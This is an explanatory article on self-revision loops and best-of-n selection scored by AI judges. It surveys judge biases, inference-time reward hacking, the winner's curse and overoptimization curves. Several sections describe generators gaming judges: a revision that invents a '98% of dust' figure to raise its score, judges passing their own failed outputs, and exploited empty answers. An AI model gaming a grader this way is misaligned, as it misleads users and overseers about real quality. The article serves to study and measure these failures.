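# Iterative self-revision and best-of-n selection against a fixed AI judge

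## How can a loop optimize against a judge when nothing is trained?

Iterative self-revision and best-of-n selection are two ways to get better answers from a language model after its training has ended. In self-revision, the model writes a draft, receives criticism and rewrites the draft, often several times. In best-of-n selection, it writes n answers to the same request, and the user gets the one that scores highest. Both methods need a judge to tell better answers from worse ones. Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers often use another language model, or the same model with different instructions.

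The generator is the model that writes or revises a draft. The judge is the language model that scores, ranks or criticizes the result, and the judge score is the rating it gives. A judge works from a prompt and often from a rubric, a written list of criteria. A judge is fixed if its model, prompt and rubric stay the same from the first draft to the last. True quality is what the score should measure, and somebody has to establish it separately, with tests, an answer key or human raters. Those checks are imperfect too. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, treats true quality as an idealization and wants each study to state what its independent check measures.

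Training changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Self-revision and best-of-n selection leave the weights unchanged. But the answer a user receives also depends on the model's input and on which of its outputs is selected, and a judge can influence both.

### One revision loop

The best-known version of the loop comes from Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, who ran it on GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4. One model plays every part, under three different prompts:

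1. Given a task, the model writes a first draft.
2. Under a feedback prompt, the same model reads the task and the draft and writes a criticism. The prompt asks for criticism that points to particular phrases and proposes a concrete change.
3. Under a revision prompt, the model receives the task, the draft and the criticism, and writes a new draft.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until a stopping condition holds, after at most four rounds in these experiments.

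In symbols, with $x$ for the task, $y_t$ for draft number $t$ and $f_t$ for the criticism of it,

$$y_{t+1} = M(p_{\text{refine}}, x, y_0, f_0, \dots, y_t, f_t).$$

$M$ is the model, weights included, and it is identical in every round. Only the list of inputs grows.

Three months earlier, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) had used much the same step to make an assistant less harmful. The model answered a provocative request, then criticized its answer against a written principle and rewrote it four times. Unlike in the loops discussed here, the judge was not fixed, because each revision used a principle drawn at random from a set of sixteen. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues also trained a model on the revised answers, so weights did change in the end, whereas Self-Refine uses the revised answer as its final output.

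In an invented example, a shop wants a one-line summary of a cordless vacuum cleaner. The generator has the manufacturer's data sheet, which lists a weight of 2.6 kg and a running time of up to 40 minutes on the low setting. The judge receives only the summary and gives higher scores to confident detail.

| Draft | Summary | Judge score | Judge's comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A light cordless vacuum that runs for up to 40 minutes on its low setting. | 6 | How light? Give a figure. |
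| Revision 1 | A 2.6 kg cordless vacuum that runs for up to 40 minutes on its low setting. | 7 | Better, but the battery claim sounds hedged. |
| Revision 2 | A 2.6 kg cordless vacuum that runs for 40 minutes. | 8 | Stronger. How well does it clean? |
| Revision 3 | A 2.6 kg cordless vacuum that runs for 40 minutes and lifts 98% of dust in one pass. | 9 | Specific and convincing. |

Revision 1 is a real improvement. Revision 2 drops a qualification that a buyer needs, and revision 3 contains a figure that nobody measured. The score rises by one point each time, so someone who sees only the scores cannot tell the good revision from the two bad ones.

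### One best-of-n run

In best-of-n selection, the generator answers the same prompt n times. The answers differ because it picks its words partly at random. The judge scores each answer, and the program returns the one with the highest score.

Suppose the generator has a one-in-eight chance of inventing a cleaning figure each time it writes the vacuum summary, and the judge always ranks a summary with an invented figure first. A user who takes a single answer gets an invented figure 12.5% of the time. A user who takes the judge's top choice from eight gets one whenever at least one of the eight contains it, which happens with probability $1 - (7/8)^8$, or about 66%. The generator is no more likely to invent a figure than before. As Wahi points out, best-of-n can only return outputs that the unmodified generator produced, but it can make a rare output common.

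Selection does damage when the judge's errors favor some answers over others. If a judge gives every answer two points too many, the scores are inflated but the ranking stays the same, so selection does no damage.

### Selection, feedback and memory

A judge can influence the final answer by three routes, and most real systems use more than one of them.

Best-of-n optimizes against the judge through selection, by keeping the answer the judge scores highest. The generator needs no information about the judge's preferences, because a score is enough to choose between answers. A revision loop also selects if it stops as soon as the score reaches a threshold, keeping the first draft that meets it. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated research system of the same name from Google Cloud, which revises a manuscript until an AI reviewer gives it 8 out of 10 or the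 budget of review rounds runs out.

Written feedback carries much more information than a score. Given only a 6, the generator has to guess what to change, whereas "the battery claim sounds hedged" is close to an instruction. Madaan and colleagues tested how much the content of the criticism matters by replacing it with generic remarks. On a task where ChatGPT had to reverse the sentiment of a review, the result fell from 43.2 to 31.2, and with no feedback it fell to zero. This sensitivity is the reason to use a loop, since the generator acts on correct criticism. It probably acts on mistaken criticism too, because it usually has no independent way to tell the two apart.

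Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution without an Oracle*, combined selection and feedback. Their system maintains four candidate solutions. In each of three rounds, a GPT-4o judge checks every candidate against a list of yes-or-no requirements, the system keeps the better half, and the smaller GPT-4.1-nano rewrites those according to the judge's comments. On a software benchmark, the system met 61.9% of the requirements, against 39.9% for the strongest competing system. The researchers acknowledge that the process could produce solutions that merely cater to the judge's biases.

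The third route is memory. Earlier drafts, scores and objections stay in the context, the text the model reads before it writes, so they influence later drafts. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, built a method on this in which each prompt contains earlier solutions and their scores, and the model proposes new ones. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, reported that answers improve as this record grows, even when the same model supplies the scores. They concluded that the model is in effect doing reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) inside its context.

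That conclusion now looks too strong, at least for small and mid-size models. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) reproduced the improvement, then found that flipping the scores so that the best attempts had the lowest, randomizing them, or removing them barely changed the curve. In a more controlled test, they gave six models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-5-mini, five fixed earlier attempts at a coding problem and varied only the attached scores. True scores beat both flipped and random ones in 14 of 360 cases. The attempts themselves had a clearer effect. Adding earlier programs without scores to Qwen-3.5-9B's context raised the share of its new programs that matched one of them from 16.3% to 34.3%.

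Remembered scores therefore seem to have little effect, though models tend to repeat drafts they remember. Kwon and colleagues gave their models only numerical scores, mostly from software tests, so their result does not cover the written objections that most revision loops store. The effect of remembering them could be stronger or weaker. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a prompt-rewriting system, which Wahi ran in production, that does store written objections. The model that drafts changes keeps its conversation open across up to three retries, accumulating the grader's specific complaints about its earlier drafts. Wahi did this deliberately, and names it as the mechanism by which a retry loop can converge on satisfying the grader instead of doing the task.

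Designers can open or close this route separately for the author and the reviewer. *AppliedScientist* (Vats, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a system that revises rejected research papers, let the author model keep every earlier draft and review but gave the reviewer no history, so that old verdicts could not influence new ones. The author can still learn what the reviewer tends to ask for.

### Reward hacking without training

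All three routes apply optimization pressure, meaning that they favor outputs with high judge scores. Whether that is good depends on why the scores are high. Reward hacking means raising the score by exploiting the judge's faults, without making the improvement the score was supposed to measure. It is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

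A loop can optimize against a judge even if nobody intends it and the generator has no information about the judge's weaknesses. The loop only has to keep the high-scoring outputs. Wahi reports a production case in which an automatic search rewrote the instructions of a document-checking system. One rewrite, which adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, raised the judge's acceptance rate for the system's stated reasons from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system's precision in identifying actual defects did not change.

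Researchers define reward hacking in slightly different ways. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 revise application essays, and they count any significant divergence between the judge's scores and those of human raters using the same rubric. The judge–truth gap is the amount by which a judge's verdict overstates true quality on a common scale. A gap alone doesn't show that the loop caused it, because the judge may have overrated the first draft. Wahi therefore suggests subtracting the gap at the start from the gap at the end. Wahi also suggests reporting score and quality separately, since the gap can widen even when an answer improves, if its quality rises less than its score. Experiments have found both real improvements and gains in score without gains in quality.

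### Where these loops run

The pattern is now standard engineering advice. Anthropic's *Evaluator optimizer* (2024) recommends it when the criteria are clear and feedback demonstrably improves the answer, and AWS's *Workflow for evaluators and reflect-refine loops* offers cloud customers much the same pattern.

Agent products, in which a model carries out long tasks with tools, have since built in this kind of revision loop. Anthropic's *Define outcomes* describes a service in which the developer supplies a rubric, a separate grader checks the work against it, and the agent uses the grader's explanation to try again. The default is three iterations and the maximum is twenty. The grader runs in its own context, separate from the agent's reasoning, which partly limits optimization through memory. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that the feature raised task success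 by up to 10 points over an ordinary prompting loop in internal tests.

Some coding tools do something similar. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the command /goal makes a second, smaller model check a stated condition after every turn. If the checker decides the condition isn't met, the agent uses the checker's reason to guide its next turn. The checker doesn't run commands or open files and sees only what the agent has put into the conversation, so checking a condition such as "all tests pass" depends on the agent showing the test output. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar goal feature. Seshadri and Runkle (2026), in *Introducing Rubrics*, describe a grader for LangChain's agent toolkit that can run the tests itself. In their example, the grader reported that a function crashed on nested lists, and the agent fixed it on the second attempt. Cursor, a code editor, introduced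 a judge for best-of-n selection. After several parallel agents have finished the same task, the judge recommends one solution and explains the choice in a comment.

The writing tool Spiral scores each draft against its publisher's editorial principles and the user's voice, and returns only drafts that score high enough. *Outcomes* (Nowicki and Bhat, 2026) shows developers how to have a research brief revised until a grader has checked every quotation and passed the brief. Automated research goes furthest, since in ScientistTwo and AppliedScientist a reviewer's complaint can lead to new experiments as well as new wording.

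### Why the pressure is easy to miss

Reward hacking can occur at inference, meaning while a finished model is in use. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists it as a separate category because the parameters stay fixed while context and feedback loops change the outputs. When developers train a model against a score, they expect trouble and can inspect saved copies of the model from successive stages and a record of the reward. Bai and colleagues, for example, noticed during training that over-trained models had begun to add stock phrases like "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to their answers, which they called "Goodharting". A revision loop produces no series of models to compare, and the generator is the same file before and after, so developers may miss that anything has adapted.

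A loop can optimize against a judge even when every component works as specified. In an early prototype of Wahi's system, a search for better judging instructions replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The software could no longer read the judge's replies, so it silently filled in a rating of 3 everywhere. Those 3s happened to be closer to the reference ratings than the judge's real scores had been, so the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the search selected the placeholder.

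An 8 out of 10 for a first draft is different evidence from an 8 for the best of fifty drafts, but a finished text seldom comes with a count of the drafts and judge calls used to produce it. Anthropic's outcomes service logs each round for the developer, including the grader's verdict and explanation but not its internal reasoning. A client who receives a finished spreadsheet doesn't see that log unless the developer shares it.

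## Which errors do AI judges make when comparing answers to the same task?

A judge's errors come from different sources, and a loop can exploit some of them far more than others. A rough model of the score that a judge gives answer $i$ separates them:

$$s_i = \text{round}(q_i + b_i + e_i)$$

Here $q_i$ is the answer's true quality, $b_i$ is the amount that the judge's systematic preferences (such as a preference for length) add or subtract, and $e_i$ is random noise, which changes if the judge scores the same answer again. Rounding represents judges' tendency to use only a few of the available scores.

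Noise in the judge's scores makes best-of-n selection less effective, but doesn't bias it toward any particular kind of answer. The winner tends to have a score that is too high by chance. Noise doesn't push revisions based on the judge's feedback in a consistent direction either, although a loop that repeats until a draft passes will eventually pass one by chance.

An AI judge's main weakness is its systematic preference for certain features. Selection picks out answers that already have a favored feature. Revision based on the judge's written feedback may add more of it, until later drafts have more than any first draft had.

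Rounding scores produces ties, and if a program has to break a tie at random, the judge's scores don't help it choose between the tied answers. In a revision loop, a small real improvement may not change the score, and then only the judge's written comment can indicate that the revision helped.

Current judges are fairly repeatable. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, sent the same pairs of answers twice to five recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5. On a mixed set of user questions, the models gave the same verdict both times for 91% to 98% of the pairs. But a repeatable verdict isn't necessarily sound. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared 21 judges and found that one of the most repeatable, Qwen 3 8B, also had the strongest preference for answers based on their position.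 Asking a judge several times and averaging the results reduces noise but doesn't remove such biases, as *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) points out in a study of essay scoring.

### Position and length

Zheng and colleagues described the classic preferences of AI judges in 2023. The judges they tested tended to favor answers in a certain position, longer answers and their own answers. The same paper introduced MT-Bench, a set of chat questions with human verdicts on pairs of answers.

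Position bias, in which the order of the answers affects the verdict, was once severe. Norman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which swapping the order of two answers changed 25% to 50% of verdicts. In tests by Lukassen and colleagues, swapping changed 37 more verdicts per 100 than repetition alone would for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 more for GPT-4o, both older judges. For the five 2026 judges, the figure was at most 6.

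Some AI judges still show position bias, meaning that the order of the answers affects their verdicts. Norman and colleagues measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from one half, and found differences ranging from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19 points for Qwen 3 8B. On one collection of long texts, *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 gave inconsistent verdicts in 55.6% of pairs when the order was swapped.

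AI judges tend to be less consistent when the answers are close in quality. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave 13 judges six answers to each of 650 questions. When six models of very different ability had written the answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave inconsistent verdicts on 7% of pairs when the order of the two answers was swapped, and GPT-5-Chat on 14%. When a single model had written all six, as in an ordinary best-of-n run, the rates rose to 25% and 44%. These rates include noise as well as position bias. People's inconsistency also rose, from 14.5% to 33.2%, with different people seeing the two orders. When the judge wrote its criteria once per question and reused them for every pair, its inconsistency fell by about a sixth.

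A generator can't change its answer's position by what it writes, and a developer can cancel a judge's position bias by having it compare the answers in both orders. But if a program always shows the old draft first and the revision second, a judge with a position bias will consistently favor one of them across rounds.

Whether judges favor longer answers is less clear, because recent results seem to conflict. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict (below 0.011 for all 21 judges), though they tested only one comparison prompt. Lukassen and colleagues had a model pad answers with redundant sentences and found that the 2026 judges penalized padding, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo had rewarded it. Yet in *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, the judge picked the longer answer in 68.7% of the cases where people saw a tie and the judge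 did not.

These results are compatible because padding repeats what an answer already contains, whereas a longer answer usually contains more material. A judge can therefore penalize padding and still favor longer answers. For example, the invented cleaning figure in the vacuum summary makes the summary longer and seemingly more informative. The pairs that people call equal are also more relevant here, since best-of-n often chooses between answers of similar quality. The preference for length varies by judge. Relative to people, GPT-4o-mini favored longer answers by 11.3 points, while Qwen2.5-7B slightly favored shorter ones.

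### Polish, tone and citations

AI judges often choose the worse of two answers when it looks better. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested 50 open-weight judges (models anyone can download) on pairs like this from the LLMBar benchmark. The judges agreed with the human labels 45.6% of the time, worse than a coin flip, even when results were averaged over both orders of the answers. On the benchmark's easy pairs, the median judge reached 89%. Always choosing the shorter answer would have scored 79.9% on the hard pairs, which suggests that length contributed substantially to the errors.

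Mukherjee and Sitaram also trained a small classifier on the judges' internal activations, the numbers a model computes before it gives a verdict. The classifier matched the human preference 84.6% of the time, and 68.6% after they removed the influence of length and other surface features. So the activations often contained the relevant information even when the verdict was wrong, but a revision or selection loop receives only the verdict.

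Tone still affects the newest models. Lukassen and colleagues tested five 2026 judges on pairs of correct answers, one clearer than the other. The judges chose the clearer answer 94% to 98% of the time, but only 77% to 84% of the time after GPT-4-Turbo rewrote the pairs in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone or padded them with filler. Part of the drop may be legitimate, because an angry rewrite can also be less clear. The same judges hardly reacted to a claim that most people preferred one answer, or to a famous model's name attached to it.

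Surprisingly, adding an invented reference to the better answer made the judges less likely to choose it. Some of the references were implausible, so the penalty may have been justified. But if a judge marks down citations in general, best-of-n will favor uncited answers, and a revision loop may delete its sources.

These experiments did not test a confident tone. It is plausible that AI judges prefer confident detail, as the judge in the vacuum example does, but the experiments don't establish it. That judge also never saw the data sheet, which is a separate handicap from any preference about style.

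### A judge's own family

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that models favor their own outputs, and linked this to the models' ability to recognize their own text. But a strong model may prefer its own answer because the answer is better.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by using requirements that a program can check, such as an instruction to avoid commas or a unit test for code. They looked only at outputs that had failed a requirement and counted how often a judge passed them anyway. Some judges were more than 50% more likely to pass a failed output when it was their own. The largest gap was on a coding benchmark, where GPT-5 passed its own failed outputs at about 20 times the rate for those of unrelated models, even though 97% of its verdicts there were correct. On medical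 conversations, where the criteria are more subjective, self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points.

Other results make self-preference look smaller. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeated the experiments of four well-known papers with a control for how uncertain the judge was. On hard questions, a judge may pick its own wrong answer more or less at random, and this uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that when stronger models preferred their own answers, those answers were often objectively better. Judges still favored their own worse answers on tasks they did badly.

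Self-preference remains in some judges even after controlling for answer quality. *Play Favorites* (2025) adjusted for quality and found self-preference in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, almost none in two weaker Claude models, and a bias against its own answers in Llama 3 8B. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found modest leniency toward the judge's own model family among Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. Hiding the author's name removed only about 8% of the bias in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a medical comparison.

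If a model scores all of its own answers too high by the same amount, this changes the result only when answers from several models compete or when a revision loop stops at a fixed passing score. Self-revision has a worse problem, because a model that passes its own failed outputs will leave the failure out of its criticism, and so isn't prompted to fix it in the next draft.

### Good agreement, poor choices

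Developers usually validate a judge by correlating its scores with human ratings or some other reference over many tasks. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows why a judge with a respectable correlation can still be poor at selecting the best answer.

The study uses 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each prompt has four serious answers from Llama models, and each answer has a reference score that Landesberg treats as a stand-in for true quality. GPT-5 scored each answer separately on a scale from 0 to 100. Across all answers, its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores. Landesberg writes that teams often assume a judge with this level of correlation is safe to optimize against.

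Best-of-4 selection needs something narrower, the ability to rank four answers to one prompt. To isolate it, Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average from the scores of its answers and correlated what was left. This within-prompt correlation was only 0.27. To express what that costs, the study uses recovery, the share of the possible gain that the judge captures:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{Q_{\text{judge}} - Q_{\text{random}}}{Q_{\text{best}} - Q_{\text{random}}}$$

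When choosing among four answers to the same task, GPT-5 picked the best one 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for a random pick. Its choices achieved 21.0% of the improvement in average quality that always picking the best answer would give over picking at random.

Landesberg illustrates the problem with four answers whose true qualities are 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A perfect selector picks the 0.90 answer. If the judge gives all four the same score, the program picks at random and the chosen answer's quality averages 0.74, so recovery is zero.

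Suppose we add an invented second prompt that is much harder, with answers whose true quality is 0.30, 0.12, 0.10 and 0.08. If the judge gives 75 to every answer to the first prompt and 15 to every answer to the second, its scores correlate with true quality at about 0.96 across the eight answers, because the prompt with better answers gets the higher scores. But the scores can't be used to choose between answers to the same prompt. In the real data, differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores.

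Ties added to the problem. GPT-5 used only about 20 of the available values and gave identical scores to 67% of the pairs of answers to the same prompt. Rescaling the scores afterwards can't separate these answers. Averaging repeated scores helps a little. In a test on 500 prompts, using five scores per answer reduced the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%, but raised accuracy only from 48.4% to 51.4%.

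An easy test set can hide these errors. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each prompt, the overall correlation rose to 0.82 and recovery to 67.2%, but the judge was no better at telling the other answers apart.

Landesberg tried five other judges on 500 of the prompts and found a gap between overall and within-prompt correlation for all of them, but the harm it caused varied widely.

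| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

A better judge clearly helps, so the 21% figure is not fixed. But the main data mix answers from different models and instructions, which probably makes choosing easier than in most best-of-n runs. Landesberg ran a pilot on 24 prompts in which one model, Llama 3.3 70B, wrote all four answers to each prompt and GPT-4.1-mini judged them. With GPT-5.2's scores as the reference, the overall correlation was 0.70 and recovery was 2.2%. Twenty-four prompts are too few for a firm estimate, but the drop fits what Feng and colleagues saw when one model wrote all the answers.

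### Comparing pairs instead of scoring

One way to reduce ties is to show the judge both answers and ask which is better. Landesberg tried this with GPT-5 on 7,000 pairs that it had also scored separately. Ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. GPT-5 could often distinguish answers that it had scored equally. Among the tied pairs where the reference preferred one answer, it almost always made a choice when comparing them directly, and 78.5% of those choices were right.

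However, this was a choice between two answers, and 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad one, which inflates recovery. In a stricter test, the judge compared all six possible pairs among four answers, and pairwise judging did worse than scoring each answer separately. Recovery fell from 26.2% to 12.3% for GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts and from 79.8% to 68.6% for GPT-5 on 40, while the comparisons used more than twice as many tokens (the word fragments by which providers bill). The samples are small, but the results justify testing pairwise judging on the actual task before paying for it. Pairwise judging can also worsen self-preference, which Pombal and colleagues found to be significantly more severe there than when judges scored answers or checked requirements one by one.

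### Which weaknesses get found

A judge may have many weaknesses that a given loop never exploits. People can deliberately write text to fool a judge, but a loop that isn't designed to do this exploits only the weaknesses that its generator's answers happen to trigger.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether one can predict which of a judge's weaknesses a model will exploit first. Unlike self-revision and best-of-n selection, their experiment changed the model's weights. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on math problems, with a judge's verdict as the only reward, and tracked 14 kinds of empty answer that some judges mark as correct. They calculated the "exposure" of each kind by multiplying how often the model produced it before training by how often the judge accepted it.

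Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first kind of empty answer to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. It was the kind the judge accepted most readily in only 6 of those runs, and the kind the model produced most often in only 2. A judge's general accuracy predicted exploitation poorly. On hard problems, a judge with 97.9% accuracy led to exploitation in all three of its runs, while one with 93.3% accuracy did so in one of three. No exploitation occurred on easy problems, probably because an accepted empty answer has less of an advantage when many honest answers also pass.

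The researchers first had to introduce the empty answers by fine-tuning the model on examples of them. Before that, it had produced only 19 in 174,760 responses. At that rate, fewer than 0.2% of best-of-16 runs would contain one for a judge to select. Unlike selection, training makes a model produce a rare successful answer more often.

The product of the two rates should still be a useful guide to best-of-n, although Lyu and colleagues didn't test it there. By that measure, the invented cleaning figure is a serious weakness. In a revision loop, though, the generator's rate can change, because a question from the judge about how well the vacuum cleans makes an invented figure more likely in the next draft.

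## How far does keeping the best of n answers inflate the score?

Best-of-n selection inflates the judge score even if the judge has no bias toward any kind of answer. An answer can win because it is good or because the judge happened to overrate it, and the typical winner is both somewhat better than average and somewhat overrated. Economists call this the winner's curse, because the highest bidder in an auction is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun et al., 2025) applies the term to best-of-n.

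How much harm this inflation does depends mainly on the judge's largest errors. Ordinary errors make selection less useful than it looks. Rare, very large errors can cancel the benefit, and sampling more answers makes one more likely.

### Quality plus error

A simpler version of the earlier score model shows the size of the effect:

$$s_i = q_i + e_i$$

As before, $q_i$ is true quality, but the error $e_i$ now includes both the judge's systematic preferences and its random noise, because best-of-n selects for both. This version leaves out rounding.

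Suppose an answer's score is its quality plus the judge's error. Suppose also that, among answers to one prompt, quality and error are independent and each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. One point is then one standard deviation of quality, or roughly how far a typical answer is from the average. The score has a variance of 2, so its standard deviation is about 1.41.

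The highest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 1.77 on average, so the winner of a best-of-16 run scores about 1.77 × 1.41 ≈ 2.50 points above the average answer. Quality and error vary equally, so each accounts for half of that lead on average. The winner is about 1.25 points better than the average answer, and the judge overrates it by the other 1.25. A perfect judge would have picked an answer about 1.77 points better than average.

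Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove the general rule for normal distributions. If $V_q$ and $V_e$ are the variances of quality and error, and the average score and average quality are both zero, an answer with score $s$ has an expected quality of

$$\frac{V_q}{V_q + V_e}\, s.$$

For 16 answers and a quality variance of 1, this gives the following results.

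| Variance of the judge's error | Correlation of score and quality | Rise in score | Rise in quality | Judge–truth gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.89 | 1.97 | 1.58 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 3.95 | 0.79 | 3.16 |
| 9 | 0.32 | 5.58 | 0.56 | 5.03 |

With a worse judge, best-of-n selection raises the winning answer's score more but its quality less. Someone who compares two judges by this score gain could easily pick the worse one.

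In this model, recovery (the share of the possible gain that the judge captures) equals the correlation between score and quality among answers to the same prompt. This roughly fits Landesberg's measurements for GPT-5.2, where both are about 0.7.

A user who knows roughly how large the judge's errors are can correct the winner's score with the same formula. With equal variances, a lead of 2.50 points shrinks to 1.25. The correction removes the expected inflation from the reported score but doesn't change which answer wins.

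### Rare, large errors

If the judge's errors follow a normal distribution, the judge overestimates an answer by more than five standard deviations only about once in 3.5 million answers. Many real quantities have heavier tails, meaning that extreme values are much more common. If the judge's errors have heavy tails and quality doesn't, a very high score is more likely to come from a huge error than from outstanding quality.

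In an invented example, a judge scores 99% of answers perfectly and overrates the other 1%, chosen at random, by 10 to 1,000 points. An overrated answer always beats the correctly scored ones, and if there are several, the most overrated one wins. Since these errors have nothing to do with quality, the winner is an average answer. Selection helps only if none of the n answers is overrated, which happens with probability $0.99^n$.

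Keeping the answer the judge scores highest out of 4 raises true quality by an average of 0.99 points. The gain rises to 1.50 with 16 answers, then falls to 1.23 with 64 and 0.22 with 256. The judge is right about 99 in 100 answers throughout, but a larger sample is more likely to include an answer it misjudges, and one such answer is enough to make the selection go wrong.

The gain in this example falls toward zero but never below it. Best-of-n does worse than a random pick only when high scores go with low quality. The invented cleaning figure in the vacuum summary is one such case, because it makes the text more impressive to the judge but less true.

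### How far selection moves the output

Researchers often describe the strength of selection by how far it moves the distribution of outputs, instead of by n. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. If $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the generator writes answer $y$, and $\pi_n(y)$ is the probability that best-of-n returns it, then

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_n \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y \pi_n(y) \log \frac{\pi_n(y)}{\pi(y)}.$$

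The fraction is how many times more common selection has made an answer. KL divergence is the average logarithm of this fraction over the answers users receive. It is zero if selection changes nothing. The unit is the nat if the logarithms are natural.

For best-of-n there is a standard formula:

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The formula comes from ranking all possible answers by judge score and giving each a position $u$ between 0 and 1. A single random answer is equally likely to land anywhere in that range. The highest of n answers lands at $u$ with density $n u^{n-1}$, and the average logarithm of this density is the formula. The next table also includes the rises in score and quality from the model with equal variances.

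| n | KL divergence (nats) | Rise in score | Rise in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 3.31 | 1.66 |

Each fourfold increase in n quadruples the cost but adds less than 1.4 nats, and the gains shrink too.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound, although many papers treated it as exact. It is nearly exact if the generator is unlikely to write the same answer twice. If no single answer has a probability above $\delta$, the formula is too high by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. For 16 answers, none with a probability above one in a million, the error is less than 0.0005 nats. Essays and long programs usually meet this condition.

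The formula often overstates the divergence when answers are short. Beirami and colleagues give the example of a generator that writes 0 or 1 with equal probability and a judge that prefers 1. Selection can at most make 1 certain, which doubles its probability, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69 nats. The formula gives 1.84 nats for 16 answers and grows without limit as the number of answers increases. Ties in the judge's scores also reduce the true divergence. If every answer gets the same score, selection leaves the distribution unchanged, however many answers the program samples.

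KL divergence doesn't distinguish useful from harmful movement. Gao and colleagues also found that training a model against a score uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same effect, so KL can't be used to compare different methods. The best-of-n formula for KL doesn't apply to a revision loop, because the judge's comments change what the generator writes.

### The curve that Gao and colleagues measured

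In the classic study, Gao and colleagues measured how true quality changes as n grows. They used reward models, which are language models trained to score answers so that the scores predict which of two answers people will prefer. A prompted judge with a written rubric is a different kind of scorer, but best-of-n uses both the same way.

Asking people to rate enough answers would have been too expensive, so the researchers replaced human raters with a reward model with 6 billion parameters, whose scores they called "gold". They trained smaller proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 pairs of answers labeled by the gold model. A GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters then wrote many answers to each prompt. For each n, the researchers took the answer with the highest proxy score and looked up its gold score.

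The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score continued to rise. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, a simple curve described the average gold gain:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d).$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how fast quality rises at the start, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the curve bends down. Quality peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, with a gain of $\alpha^2/4\beta$. At twice that distance the gain is zero, and beyond it the selected answers are worse than random ones. Doubling the distance quadruples the KL divergence, which takes far more samples. If quality peaked at 16 answers, for example, the gain would return to zero at about 4,200.

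The researchers chose this curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers. They then ran best-of-n with up to 60,000 answers, and the curve predicted the gold scores well. So it probably describes a real pattern in these models, though nobody has shown that it holds for prompted judges.

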